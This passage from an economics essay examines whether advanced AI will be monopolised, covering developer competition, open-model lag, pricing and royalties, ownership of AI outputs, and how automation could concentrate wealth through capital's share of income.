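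Falling prices are their most direct evidence. By their account, OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads) for o3 at the start of 2025 and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 in August. Epoch AI, a research group, dates o3's public release to April, so the price may have fallen faster than they say. Models also differ in ways that customers care about. Someone who prefers Claude for writing code and ChatGPT for mathematics may pay for both, even if one is better on average.

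Even if AI does turn out to be a natural monopoly, Goldstein and Salib would leave the market alone for now. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who showed that innovation is greatest when firms face enough competition to keep improving but can still profit from doing so. A lead of about six months might provide that balance. Regulating AI like an electricity company, with officials setting prices and quality, would require predicting the best direction for a technology that the leading experts disagree about.

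### Huge revenues, thin margins

AI companies could be very large even with low profit margins. Goldstein and Salib describe a future they call plausible rather than likely, in which the world economy grows by 10 per cent a year and reaches $672 trillion in 2045. Four AI companies have automated about 6 per cent of that economy and take in $10 trillion each, roughly 15 times what Walmart or Amazon takes in today. Because they compete fiercely, they keep only 1 per cent of this revenue as profit, about the margin of an American grocery chain.

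Each company would therefore earn $100 billion a year, as the most successful technology companies already do in a much smaller economy. The investors who paid for the technology would do poorly. Most of the gain would go to customers, and wealth inequality might fall.

Goldstein and Salib say that these companies would nonetheless be "immensely powerful", although they don't explain why. One reason may be that each company would, by their figures, be doing work worth about 1.5 per cent of world output, and hospitals, banks and ministries would depend on it. Competition would stop the owners from charging these customers much more than cost, but it wouldn't stop them from using the system for their own political ends.

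The gains could also go to another part of the supply chain. A company that controlled the chips could raise its prices until it took most of the surplus, leaving AI companies with margins just as thin. Goldstein and Salib accept this possibility and take no position on whether today's chip companies will keep their market power.

### The market in late 2026

The top developers are close together. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines many tests of AI models into an index. Early in the year OpenAI led with 50 points, followed by Anthropic with 49 and Google with 48, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. In June Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was four points ahead of every other model, but customers could not use it at the time. On a revised index in September, Anthropic and OpenAI tied at 53 and Meta came third with 48. By November Gemini 4 Neon had put Google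 back in third place.

Developers whose models score similarly can still differ in how many customers they have. Goldstein and Salib report that ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, and Korinek and Vipra warn that habit makes it hard for a competitor to lure users away. OpenAI could therefore keep most of the consumer market without having the best model.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024 (*Artificial Intelligence markets*, 2026). It also found that the number offering the best available performance at some price rose from two to eight over three years. Prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026, halving about once a year. Customers' bills didn't necessarily fall as fast, because AI agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do.

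Goldstein and Salib's argument depends most on how quickly followers catch up. Several groups have measured how far the best downloadable models lag behind the best closed ones. *Open-weight models* collects Epoch AI's measurements, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports one by the UK government's AI Security Institute. A third analysis, *How far behind are open models*, compares tests with public questions to tests with secret ones.

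| Measured by | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AI Security Institute, August 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
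| *How far behind are open models* | Secret tests | 8 to 10 months |

The six-month lag that Goldstein and Salib assume is about right, but the lag is not shrinking. It is also longer on tests whose questions are secret, possibly because developers can prepare their models for questions they have seen.

Measuring the lag in months can also hide a large difference in ability. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), the best downloadable model in June, GLM-5.2, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index. That matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60.

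Models from developers behind the leader are cheaper to use. In July Artificial Analysis put Kimi K3, a downloadable Chinese model, within three points of Claude Fable 5, at $0.94 per task against $2.75. However, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 tests that Kimi K3's developer published. Willison, a software developer and blogger, highlights a DeepSeek model that cost about 3 cents per task, while the models that beat it cost between 40 cents and $3.

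Entering the market at the frontier costs far more than the $1 billion in Goldstein and Salib's example. The OECD reports that the five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025. In June it reported a forecast of $660 billion for 2026, and the companies have raised their plans since. A newcomer would not have to match these sums, because much of the money goes to data centres whose computing is rented to other companies. But Anthropic, which has no cloud business, has $70.7 billion of commitments falling due in a single year. Part of that is the cost of serving customers, which would be lower for a smaller firm. Even so, a new competitor at the frontier probably needs tens of billions of dollars or a very rich partner, while a fast follower needs much less.

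Chips and cloud computing remain far more concentrated than models. According to the OECD, Nvidia had 90 per cent of the market for graphics chips in 2023, and the three largest cloud companies had 74 per cent of the cloud market. Google, Amazon and Microsoft now design their own AI chips, which gives Nvidia some competition. But they are also the three largest cloud companies, so their chips do little to increase the number of firms that control computing power.

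One developer won't necessarily dominate the market. A company that only sells chips does better with many customers than with one powerful buyer, and Vipra and Korinek note that Nvidia gave the newer cloud company CoreWeave preferential access to its chips. The greater danger comes from suppliers that can favour their own models. Google, for example, has its own models but also supplies Anthropic and owns more than a tenth of it.

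The evidence so far fits a small group of leaders with many cheaper followers better than a monopoly. *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, an advocacy group sceptical of antitrust intervention, goes further and suggests that fears of a monopoly go beyond the evidence. That is fair for models, but the OECD expects the risks across the whole supply chain to grow. A market with three or four leaders also has problems. Vipra and Korinek point out that so few companies could collude on prices or release dates, though in 2023 they knew of no case of AI developers doing so.

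### What would overturn the reply

Goldstein and Salib's argument would fail if one developer gained a lead that others could not close by imitation. Falling training costs make it cheaper for a follower to reach a fixed level of performance, but the follower can still drop further behind if the leader improves faster than costs fall. Korinek and Vipra describe how a developer might gain such a lead by using its better AI internally to speed up work on its next model. The lead would grow as long as further progress did not become too difficult too quickly.

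Secrecy would make such a lead harder to close. Followers learn from published research and from staff they hire away, and they can train their own models on a leading model's answers. Vipra and Korinek report that early attempts to train on ChatGPT's answers copied its style but not its breadth of ability. If a developer kept its best system for internal use, rivals could not train on its answers. Public rankings would not show the lead either, so the market could look competitive while one company was far ahead.

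Followers might also stop giving their models away. Goldstein and Salib list Meta among the companies that offer free models, and Meta built its reputation in AI on the downloadable Llama series. But Epoch AI lists Meta's newer Muse Spark as available only through Meta's own service. Muse Spark is still a cheap competitor (version 1.1 cost 26 cents per task in July), but customers can't keep a copy, so Meta could raise the price or cut them off. If the Chinese developers did the same, competition would depend entirely on companies that could withdraw their models at any time.

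A shortage of computing power could protect a leader even if rivals had equally good models. A rival without enough chips can't take many of the leader's customers, however low its price. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

Even a six-month lead may be enough for some kinds of output. A developer that launches a legal drafting service six months after the leader can still compete for clients, but one that develops the same drug six months late may find that the leader already holds the patent.

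## How much of the value can the system's owner keep?

Competition limits what a developer can charge. To see by how much, suppose a developer sells units of AI work, such as finished legal briefs, and each unit costs $20 in computing. The most eager buyer would pay almost $100 for one, the next a dollar less, and so on. Demand is then P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of units people buy at that price.

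If everyone who valued a unit at more than $20 got one, the developer would supply 80 units. The total gain, meaning what the units are worth to buyers minus what they cost to make, would be ½ × 80 × 80 = $3,200.

A monopolist that charges everyone the same price P earns (P − 20) × (100 − P), which is highest when P is $60. It sells 40 units and keeps $1,600. Its buyers value their units at $80 on average and pay $60, so together they gain $800. The other $800 is lost because 40 more people value a unit at more than its $20 cost but won't pay $60.

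Now suppose a fast follower sells a slightly worse version at its cost of $20, and each buyer values that version at $15 less than the leader's. The leader can then charge at most $35. At that price, the leader sells 65 units and keeps $975.

A monopolist that knew the most each buyer would pay could charge that amount and keep the whole $3,200. A superhuman system might help its owner get close to this, since customers tell it a lot about their work and finances. But that knowledge is much less valuable when there is a follower, because nobody will pay the leader more than $35. The leader can then use it only to add some sales to people who value a unit at between $20 and $35.

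| Market | Leader keeps | Buyers gain | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One price, no follower | $1,600 | $800 | $800 |
| One price, with a follower | $975 | $2,112.50 | $112.50 |
| A personal price for each buyer, no follower | $3,200 | $0 | $0 |
| A personal price for each buyer, with a follower | $1,087.50 | $2,112.50 | $0 |

The leader also has to pay for training and research out of whatever it keeps.

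### What innovators have kept in the past

Real innovators have usually kept far less than the leader in this example. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that US innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. Nordhaus counted only profits above the normal return on investment and risk, so a company that only recovered its research spending plus that normal return would count as keeping nothing.

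In Nordhaus's model, an innovation lowers the cost of making something, and the innovator at first keeps a fraction of the saving. Nordhaus put this fraction at about 7 per cent. At that rate, if an invention cuts the cost of a product from $10 to $8, the innovator can charge $8.14 and keep 14 cents of the $2 saving.

That fraction then shrinks as patents expire, rivals copy the idea and better products appear. After θ years it is

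αe^(−λθ)

where λ is the rate of erosion, which Nordhaus set at 20 per cent a year. The innovator's 14 cents falls to about 5 cents after five years and less than 2 cents after ten. The $2 saving itself lasts, so buyers get more and more of it.

If productivity grows at a steady rate h, the innovators' extra profit as a share of costs settles at

αh / (λ − h)

With productivity growing by 1 per cent a year, that is less than 0.4 per cent.

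The 2.2 per cent compares the innovator's profits over the whole life of an innovation with everything society gains from it, both in present value. Nordhaus assumed that the economy grows by 3 per cent a year (g) and discounted future profits by 10 per cent a year (r). He did not print the formula for this step, but a simple version is

share kept = α × (r − g) / (r − g + λ)

With his rounded figures, this gives 0.07 × 0.07 / 0.27, or 1.8 per cent. If α is instead 8.3 per cent, the average of his eight main estimates, the result is 2.2 per cent.

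The 2.2 per cent estimate is less precise than it looks. Nordhaus estimated α from how profits moved with productivity, but he had to assume the rate of erosion because he could not estimate both from his data. He chose 20 per cent partly because it fits the rate at which owners let patents lapse. His other estimates of the share kept ranged from 1.3 to 3.3 per cent. American companies also profit from innovations abroad and lose some of the benefit of their own to foreigners, which could bias the estimate in either direction.

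Industries can also differ widely from the average for the whole economy. Nordhaus noted that drug companies seem to keep a substantial fraction of the value of a new medicine while its patent lasts. Farming, by contrast, became much more productive without making farmers or the makers of farm equipment especially profitable.

### What a superhuman system would change

The same formula shows how much the two inputs matter. The first row below uses Nordhaus's figures, and the others are invented.

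| Share kept at first | Erosion | Share kept overall |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 20% a year | 1.8% |
| 7% | 5% a year | 4.1% |
| 50% | 20% a year | 13% |
| 50% | 5% a year | 29% |
| 50% | Halves every six months | 2.4% |

A superhuman system could at first let its owner keep a larger share of the value it creates. Customers who buy only an AI's answers can't take it apart to see how it works, as they could with a machine. The owner could also set prices closer to what each customer would pay, and could profit from inventions in many industries at once, whereas past inventors usually profited in only one or two.

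Erosion is harder to predict. It would be slow if the owner could keep renewing its advantage with better inventions. But the last row of the table is closer to the current market, where followers match the leader within months. A developer in that position could start with half the value and end up with about the same small share as Nordhaus's innovators.

Another reason Nordhaus gave for expecting fast erosion is that information is expensive to produce but cheap to reproduce. Copying the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* once meant hiring scholars and editors, but by 2004 some online encyclopedias were free. He thought investors in the dot-com boom had overlooked this. Technology companies gained close to $6 trillion in value between 1995 and 2000, which would have made sense if they could keep 90 per cent of the value they were creating. He calculated that if they kept 7 per cent, the same improvement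 in productivity justified a gain of only about $410 billion. According to *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, this mistake may have helped inflate the bubble.

Even a small share could make an owner extremely rich. If AI added $100 trillion a year to the world economy, roughly doubling it, 2.2 per cent of the gain would be $2.2 trillion a year, more than thirty times the yearly profit from the battery monopoly imagined earlier.

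### Selling access

AI developers earn most of their money by selling access to their systems. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), listed subscriptions, charges based on use, and a free version that earns money from advertising and shopping as sources of revenue.

She also reported that revenue had closely followed the amount of computing power OpenAI could use.

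| Year | Computing power | Annual revenue rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | $2 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | $6 billion |
| 2025 | About 1.9 gigawatts | More than $20 billion |

Friar argued that more computing would have brought in more customers. But the figures also work out at roughly $10 billion of revenue per gigawatt in every year, even though the models improved enormously. One explanation is that competition forced OpenAI to pass most of the improvement on to customers. The figures don't prove this, because OpenAI also uses some of its computing for research and free users.

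Neither of the two largest independent developers keeps much of its revenue as profit. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, nearly 20 per cent below target, and that the company expected to use up $45 billion in cash over the year. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin at 11 per cent, or about $1.8 billion. Both companies are spending heavily to grow, so their margins could be very different in a more settled market.

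Selling access by the token can leave a customer with nearly all the value of a discovery. OpenAI charges $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for GPT-Rosalind, its model for biology and drug research (华尔街见闻, *OpenAI全新生命科学模型曝光，或瞄准AI制药*, 2026). A company that used a billion output tokens to find a new drug would pay $25,000 for those tokens, and OpenAI would get none of the revenue if the drug earned $1 billion a year.

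### Taking a share of customers' results

OpenAI considered changing this in early 2026. In her statement published on 18 January, Friar predicted that as AI moved into drug discovery, energy and finance, "licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing" would let the company share in the value it created. The Information reported that at the World Economic Forum in Davos she suggested OpenAI could take a "license to the drug that is discovered" with its technology.

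Many people understood this as a claim on users' discoveries. Kevin Weil of OpenAI replied that large organisations had shown interest in such partnerships but that it was "not something we're doing today", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*. He wrote that any future deal would be a special agreement with a company and would not affect individual users. In February, Altman described one possible version, in which OpenAI might cover a drug company's AI costs and "get some royalty" in return (Bloomberg Law, *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery*, 2026). He said OpenAI had no such partnerships at the time.

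Albergotti (2026), in *Why OpenAI’s drug royalties proposal won’t work*, objected that discovery is not the bottleneck in medicine. AI can suggest many promising molecules, and these do better than usual in the first safety trials, but they are no more likely to win approval. The trials are the expensive part, and a drug company that pays for them has little reason to give up a royalty in exchange for cheap software. Altman answered that scientific discovery with AI might need so much capital that OpenAI would act as an investor. A royalty would then be easier to justify, but OpenAI would earn much of it by risking its money, as any investor does.

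Albergotti's objection would also weaken if the system got better at predicting which drugs will work. A drug company might then pay a lot to avoid a failed trial. But if several developers sold equally good predictions, they would bid the royalty down, just as the follower in the pricing example brings the leader's price down to $35.

OpenAI has since adopted a more modest form of outcome-based pricing, letting some large customers pay only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a customer support request, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. This moves the risk of failure from the customer to OpenAI, but it doesn't give OpenAI a share of the customer's profits.

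Royalties on drugs also fit badly with OpenAI's latest priorities. In December its president, Greg Brockman, told staff to put "time-discounted revenue" first and to plan around six months rather than two years. OpenAI says a new medicine takes roughly 10 to 15 years to reach the US market. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a dollar of royalties received in twelve years is worth about 32 cents today. Still, Constantin reports that drug development remains one of the company's long-term bets.

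### Keeping the system in-house

An owner could avoid sharing the value with customers by using the system directly, for example to invent and sell a drug or to trade on its forecasts.

Some developers have moved in this direction. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio* that Anthropic bought the biotechnology start-up Coefficient Bio in April for roughly $400 million and announced its own biology laboratory in September. Anthropic also said that Claude had helped discover an enzyme system resembling the gene-editing tool CRISPR, though some scientists thought the company had overstated the finding. OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio in October, but Orchestra makes software that helps drug companies manage their development work, so OpenAI will be selling it to those companies rather than competing with them.

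A discovery is only part of a product. A drug also needs laboratories, patients willing to join trials, regulatory approval, factories and a sales force. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company owned by Google's parent, had not yet started a clinical trial. Its president, Max Jaderberg, called the encounter with laboratory work "humbling". Fiona Marshall of the drug company Novartis thought AI might eventually shorten discovery by five years, but said it could not replace safety trials on people.

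An established drug company already has most of what it takes to turn a discovery into a drug, so it can often earn more from the system's answers than the developer could, and it may be willing to pay more for them. Using the system in-house also takes up computing power that the developer could sell. OpenAI averages $10 billion in annual sales per gigawatt, so moving half a gigawatt from customers to its own research would cost it about $5 billion a year. The research would have to earn more than that to be worthwhile.

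Trading needs no laboratories or customers, and the owner can keep the trading methods secret. But buying an undervalued share pushes up its price, so the profit on each further purchase falls. Other traders can also learn from the price movements. Much of the profit comes from other traders' losses, so an owner could get rich this way while adding little to the economy.

AI research is the in-house use that suits developers best, because they already have the computers, the engineers and a product to improve. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic presents "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, as the core of its business plan in its prospectus, and warns that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. The company would still earn its money by selling access, but to a better system. In-house use can also lead to political power, which has no market price.

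Staff can take some of the value with them when they leave. Dina (2026) reports in *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup* that Wang, a researcher at OpenAI, was in talks in July to raise $200 million for a drug-discovery start-up. Investors were ready to value it at $2 billion, though it had no name or product. An owner whose system did the research itself would have less need to pay people like Wang well.

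### Who owns what the system produces?

A developer that sells access usually gives up its claim to the results. Anthropic's terms for businesses that build on its models give customers who follow the rules "all of our right, title, and interest—if any—in Outputs", according to ConductAtlas, a service that analyses companies' terms. The terms for ordinary users are similar, but apply only as far as the law allows. To take a share of a customer's discovery, a developer would have to change its terms or negotiate a separate contract, as Weil suggested.

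The words "if any" are there because the developer may have no rights to give. The US Copyright Office holds that copyright does not cover AI-generated material without enough human authorship. So a customer may be free to use an AI-written report but unable to stop others from copying it.

Patents raise a similar problem. In 2022, a US appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Vidal* that only a human can be an inventor. Guidance from the US patent office in November 2025 treats AI as a tool, so someone who conceives an invention with its help can still patent it. But an engineer who types "design a cheaper battery" and receives a complete design has arguably conceived nothing. The battery company imagined earlier relied on a strong patent to keep its $65 billion a year. If its system did all the inventing, that patent might be invalid, and rivals could copy the battery once they had taken one apart.

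American trade secret law protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, whether a person or a machine produced it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The protection has no fixed end, but it doesn't stop a rival from working out the same thing independently or by studying a product on sale. A patent does stop such a rival, though its owner has to publish the invention. If the law refuses patents for machine-made inventions, owners will have a stronger reason to keep their systems' discoveries secret.

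### When safety restrictions protect profits

Developers sometimes limit who can use a system because it could be dangerous. OpenAI did this with GPT-Rosalind, which it released as a research preview in April 2026. In September it opened applications to eligible organisations worldwide, under what it calls trusted access. There is a good safety reason to vet users, since medical discoveries can also be used in weapons.

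The same restriction can make a system more profitable. In the pricing example, a developer that approved only the 40 buyers willing to pay the most could charge each of them $60. That is the monopoly price, so outsiders could not tell from the price or the number of sales whether the developer restricted access to prevent misuse or to make more money. Checking applicants individually also lets the developer learn what each can afford and negotiate separate terms. For example, it could demand a royalty more easily from ten approved drug companies than from thousands of anonymous customers.

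Approved customers benefit as well, because their competitors may have to wait. Novo Nordisk and Moderna are among the drug companies that work with OpenAI. A small biotechnology company that fails the checks could fall behind them for reasons unrelated to its science.

GPT-Rosalind's restrictions probably had only a small effect of this kind. The June version scored 27.5 per cent on a test of medicinal chemistry, compared with 25.1 per cent for OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.5. A company without access to Rosalind was missing little, at least on the work this test covers. Exclusive access would be worth far more if the system were well ahead of anything on general sale.

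Such an advantage lasts only while rival developers lack a similar system or restrict theirs too. If a rival sells to everyone, the leader's restriction does little for its profits or for safety. A government rule that applied to all developers would prevent more misuse but also protect all of their prices. To reduce the conflict of interest, an independent body could decide who qualifies, using only safety criteria, and developers could be forbidden from charging approved customers more because others can't buy.

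### How quickly others find the same thing

Secrecy is worth less if rivals are about to make the same discovery. In October 2026 two companies separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture that the time needed to solve a logic puzzle called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies a list of conditions. OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026).

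Anthropic posted its own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found the central algorithm with no human input on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's release, so the model could not have copied the published result. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days of the refutation becoming public, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

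If either company had wanted to profit from the algorithm in secret, it would have had very little time before the other could do the same. This is to be expected when developers try systems of similar ability on the same famous problems. It is harder to say how often it happens with less famous ones. A company looking for a cheaper way to make a particular chemical may have no rival working on the problem. Discoveries made by only one system also attract less attention, especially when the owner keeps quiet about them.

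Rapid rediscovery doesn't always prevent a monopoly. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876, and Bell got the patent. Where a patent is available, a lead of a few days can be worth as much as a lead of ten years. Rediscovery spreads value most when the owner can't patent a discovery, as with mathematical results, or keeps it as a trade secret.

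### A monopolist that holds back AI

The price of AI also affects the wages of people who never buy it. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which companies can use either AI or certain workers for the same tasks. While companies use both, those workers can't earn more than it would cost to replace them with AI. As AI gets cheaper, their wages fall, while wages rise for the engineers and researchers who build it.

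Jackson and Kanik then replace the competing AI producers with a monopolist, which supplies less AI at a higher price. The table follows their simulations, in which the two groups of workers are the same size. In the table, AI is four times as productive as when companies first found it worth using, and total output before AI is 100.

| | Total output | Pay of replaceable workers | Pay of AI builders | AI owner's profit |
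|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Competing producers | 125 | 25 | 100 | 0 |
| Monopolist | 119 | 35 | 72 | 12 |

The monopolist's high price partly protects the replaceable workers, whose pay falls by 30 per cent instead of by half. But the economy produces less, the AI builders earn much less than they would under competition, and the owner keeps about a tenth of total output as profit. Competition would be better for workers as a whole if a government transferred some of the gains to the losers, because there would be more to divide.

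The protection for replaceable workers depends on the monopolist charging everyone the same price. In the pricing example, an owner that could charge each buyer a different price had no reason to limit supply, so it sold all 80 units. An AI monopolist with that ability would probably use as much AI as competing producers would, so replaceable workers would lose the protection and the owner would take far more of the gain.

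Jackson and Kanik leave open whether the hope of monopoly profits might speed up AI development enough to make up for the lost output. The builders do so well in their main model because it assumes that building AI takes human labour. But a superhuman system might do most of that work itself. Jackson and Kanik note that the same reasoning applies to any scarce input to AI, so part of the builders' gains could go instead to whoever owns the chips, energy and land.

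## Does wealth concentrate even if developers compete?

Competition between developers lowers the price of AI work, but it doesn't determine who has the income to buy it. In Jackson and Kanik's simulation, replaceable workers lost half their pay even when competing producers supplied AI at cost.

Wealth could still concentrate even if profit margins were thin. In Goldstein and Salib's scenario, each of the four AI companies keeps 1 per cent of its $10 trillion in revenue and spends the other $9.9 trillion on staff, chips, electricity and buildings. Today much of that spending ends up as wages, because people build data centres and run power stations. If machines did that work too, most of the money would go to the owners of the machines, buildings and land. Those owners would still earn an ordinary return on their capital, even though competition removes a company's rent.

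### When more machines raise capital's share

The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of assets rather than workers. Whether it rises as machines accumulate depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily production can swap labour for capital. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) gives an example in which wages rise 10 per cent relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20 per cent more equipment per worker, so the elasticity is 2.

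The standard production function with a constant elasticity is

Y = [aK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and a is the weight on capital. If competition pays each input what its last unit adds to output, capital's income divided by labour's income is

a/(1−a) × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

As each worker gets more machines, capital's share falls if σ is below 1, because the exponent is negative, and rises if σ is above 1, because the exponent is positive. If σ is exactly 1, the shares don't change.

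The table starts with a capital share of one third and then gives each worker a hundred times as much capital.

| Elasticity | Capital share afterwards | Output | Pay per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 1.5 times the start | 2.2 times the start |
| 1 | 33% | 4.6 times | 4.6 times |
| 2 | 83% | 16 times | 4 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is 0.5, machines are nearly useless without people to run them. A hundredfold increase in machines then makes each one almost worthless and workers very scarce by comparison, so workers receive nearly all the income. If the elasticity is 2, the extra machines stay useful and their owners take most of the gain.

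Pay rises in every row. In the last row, workers earn four times as much as before, although their share of income has dropped from 67 per cent to 17. A falling labour share therefore doesn't prove that workers are getting poorer. But only the number of machines changes in the table. A new technology that takes over workers' tasks can also cut their pay, as in Jackson and Kanik's simulation.

### Full automation and the end of a self-correcting process

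In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to keep growing unless wars or other shocks interrupt it, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future.

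Piketty's account of the past holds only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour was above 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Capital's share of income in rich countries has also stayed between about 20 and 40 per cent, and most inventions have saved labour, which suggests that labour was the scarce input. The leading economies have grown fairly steadily for centuries, whereas each invention could have permanently raised the growth rate if machines could have multiplied without more workers.

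On this view, capital accumulation used to correct itself. When the rich built more factories, the return on each factory fell and wages rose, because more factories competed for the same workers.

Full automation would end this. Trammell and Patel use the term for a world in which capital is abundant and machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it. People might still work, and might even earn high wages, but production would no longer depend on them. Owners could add machines without running short of workers, and the capital share would rise towards 100 per cent. Trammell and Patel take no position on when this will happen.

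### Who owns the machines?

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel give three figures for the United States.

| What Americans have | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Income before redistribution | 0.42 |
| Wealth | 0.75 |
| Shares in public companies | Above 0.9 |

They found no direct estimate of the last figure, so they inferred it from the holdings of broad groups. The richest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of public shares, and the poorer half own 1 per cent.

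If everyone held their wealth in a single fund that owned all the world's capital, the Gini coefficient for income, a measure of inequality, would rise to about 0.75 as wages' share of income fell to zero. Trammell and Patel expect inequality to rise further because rich and poor people own different assets. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in housing, and a cheap house doesn't help build robots or run data centres. Shares should gain more value than housing, and stakes in private AI start-ups more still. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient might settle at about 0.95, even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

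But some people save more and earn higher returns than others, and small differences compound. Suppose a rich family earns 6 per cent a year and an ordinary saver earns 4 per cent, and neither spends any of it. Over 50 years the family's fortune grows about 18-fold and the saver's about 7-fold. If the family began with 100 times as much as the saver, it ends with about 260 times as much. If the saver also has to spend half of each year's return, the family ends with nearly 700 times as much.

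Large investors can earn higher returns because some investments have high fixed costs. Researching a start-up would use up all of a small saver's money, but a billion-dollar fund can pay for it. Private companies now hold 19 per cent of US corporate capital, up from 8 per cent in 2000. Trammell and Patel link the rise to secret technology, which outsiders find hard to value and which loses value when a company publishes the details. Better financial software could narrow the gap in returns by helping small savers pool their money, but Trammell and Patel doubt the gap would close completely.

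New founders currently interrupt the concentration of wealth by building fortunes that do not come from the largest past investors. If AI systems start and run the new companies, those companies will belong to the people who already own the AI. Inheritance would then matter far more, since nobody could rebuild a lost fortune through work.

### Countries without capital

Over roughly the past 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They could import modern equipment and methods and quickly make their workers more productive. If machines could do the work anywhere, a large underused workforce would no longer attract investment. Trammell and Patel, following Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, conclude that countries' relative incomes per person would then roughly follow how much capital each had at the start.

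Natural resources would help a few countries. American companies, for example, are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the energy available there. But owners of natural resources receive only about 5 per cent of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

This part of the argument does not depend on a monopoly. A country could buy AI services at the lowest possible price and still fall behind if it had little to sell in return.

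### Albrecht's reply

Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income, perhaps greatly, but disputes that the share will therefore reach 100 per cent. Labour's share falls to zero only if machines are perfect substitutes for people in every task (an infinite elasticity of substitution) or if capital grows faster than labour forever.

The second possibility depends on savers, who add machines only while the next one earns enough each year to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. Albrecht puts that reward at 3 to 5 per cent a year. AI equipment loses value quickly because next year's model is better, and he considers a loss of 30 per cent a year plausible for the most advanced hardware. The next machine would therefore have to earn about 33 per cent a year, however many machines already existed.

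If the production function has an elasticity of 2 and the same starting point as before, an extra unit of capital earns 33 per cent at first. The return falls as capital accumulates, but never below 11 per cent.

| Return needed to add more capital | Where accumulation stops | Capital share there |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | Never | Approaches 100% |
| 15% | 33 times the starting capital | 74% |
| 20% | 6 times | 56% |
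| 33% | About where it started | About 33% |

Trammell and Patel describe the case in the first row. Albrecht thinks the economy could stay in the middle rows for a long time, or never move past them, because the rapid progress that makes machines better at replacing workers also makes last year's machines obsolete.

Both sides agree that AI hardware loses value fast, and Trammell and Patel cite an estimate of 30 per cent a year for graphics chips. But they expect returns in an automated economy to be many times higher than 5 per cent. If a robot factory could build a copy of itself every year, it would earn roughly 100 per cent, well above the required 33 per cent, at least until land, energy or minerals became scarce. The disagreement is therefore about how fast machines could reproduce themselves and for how long. Past estimates of the elasticity can't settle it, because no such factories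 exist yet.

Income would still become concentrated if capital's share of it stopped rising at 70 per cent. Herbst cites Federal Reserve figures showing that in the second quarter of 2026 the richest 1 per cent of American households held 32.5 per cent of the country's wealth and the poorer half held 2.3 per cent. If all wealth earned the same return, the richest 1 per cent would receive about 23 per cent of national income from capital alone. The poorer half would receive less than 2 per cent from capital, plus their wages.

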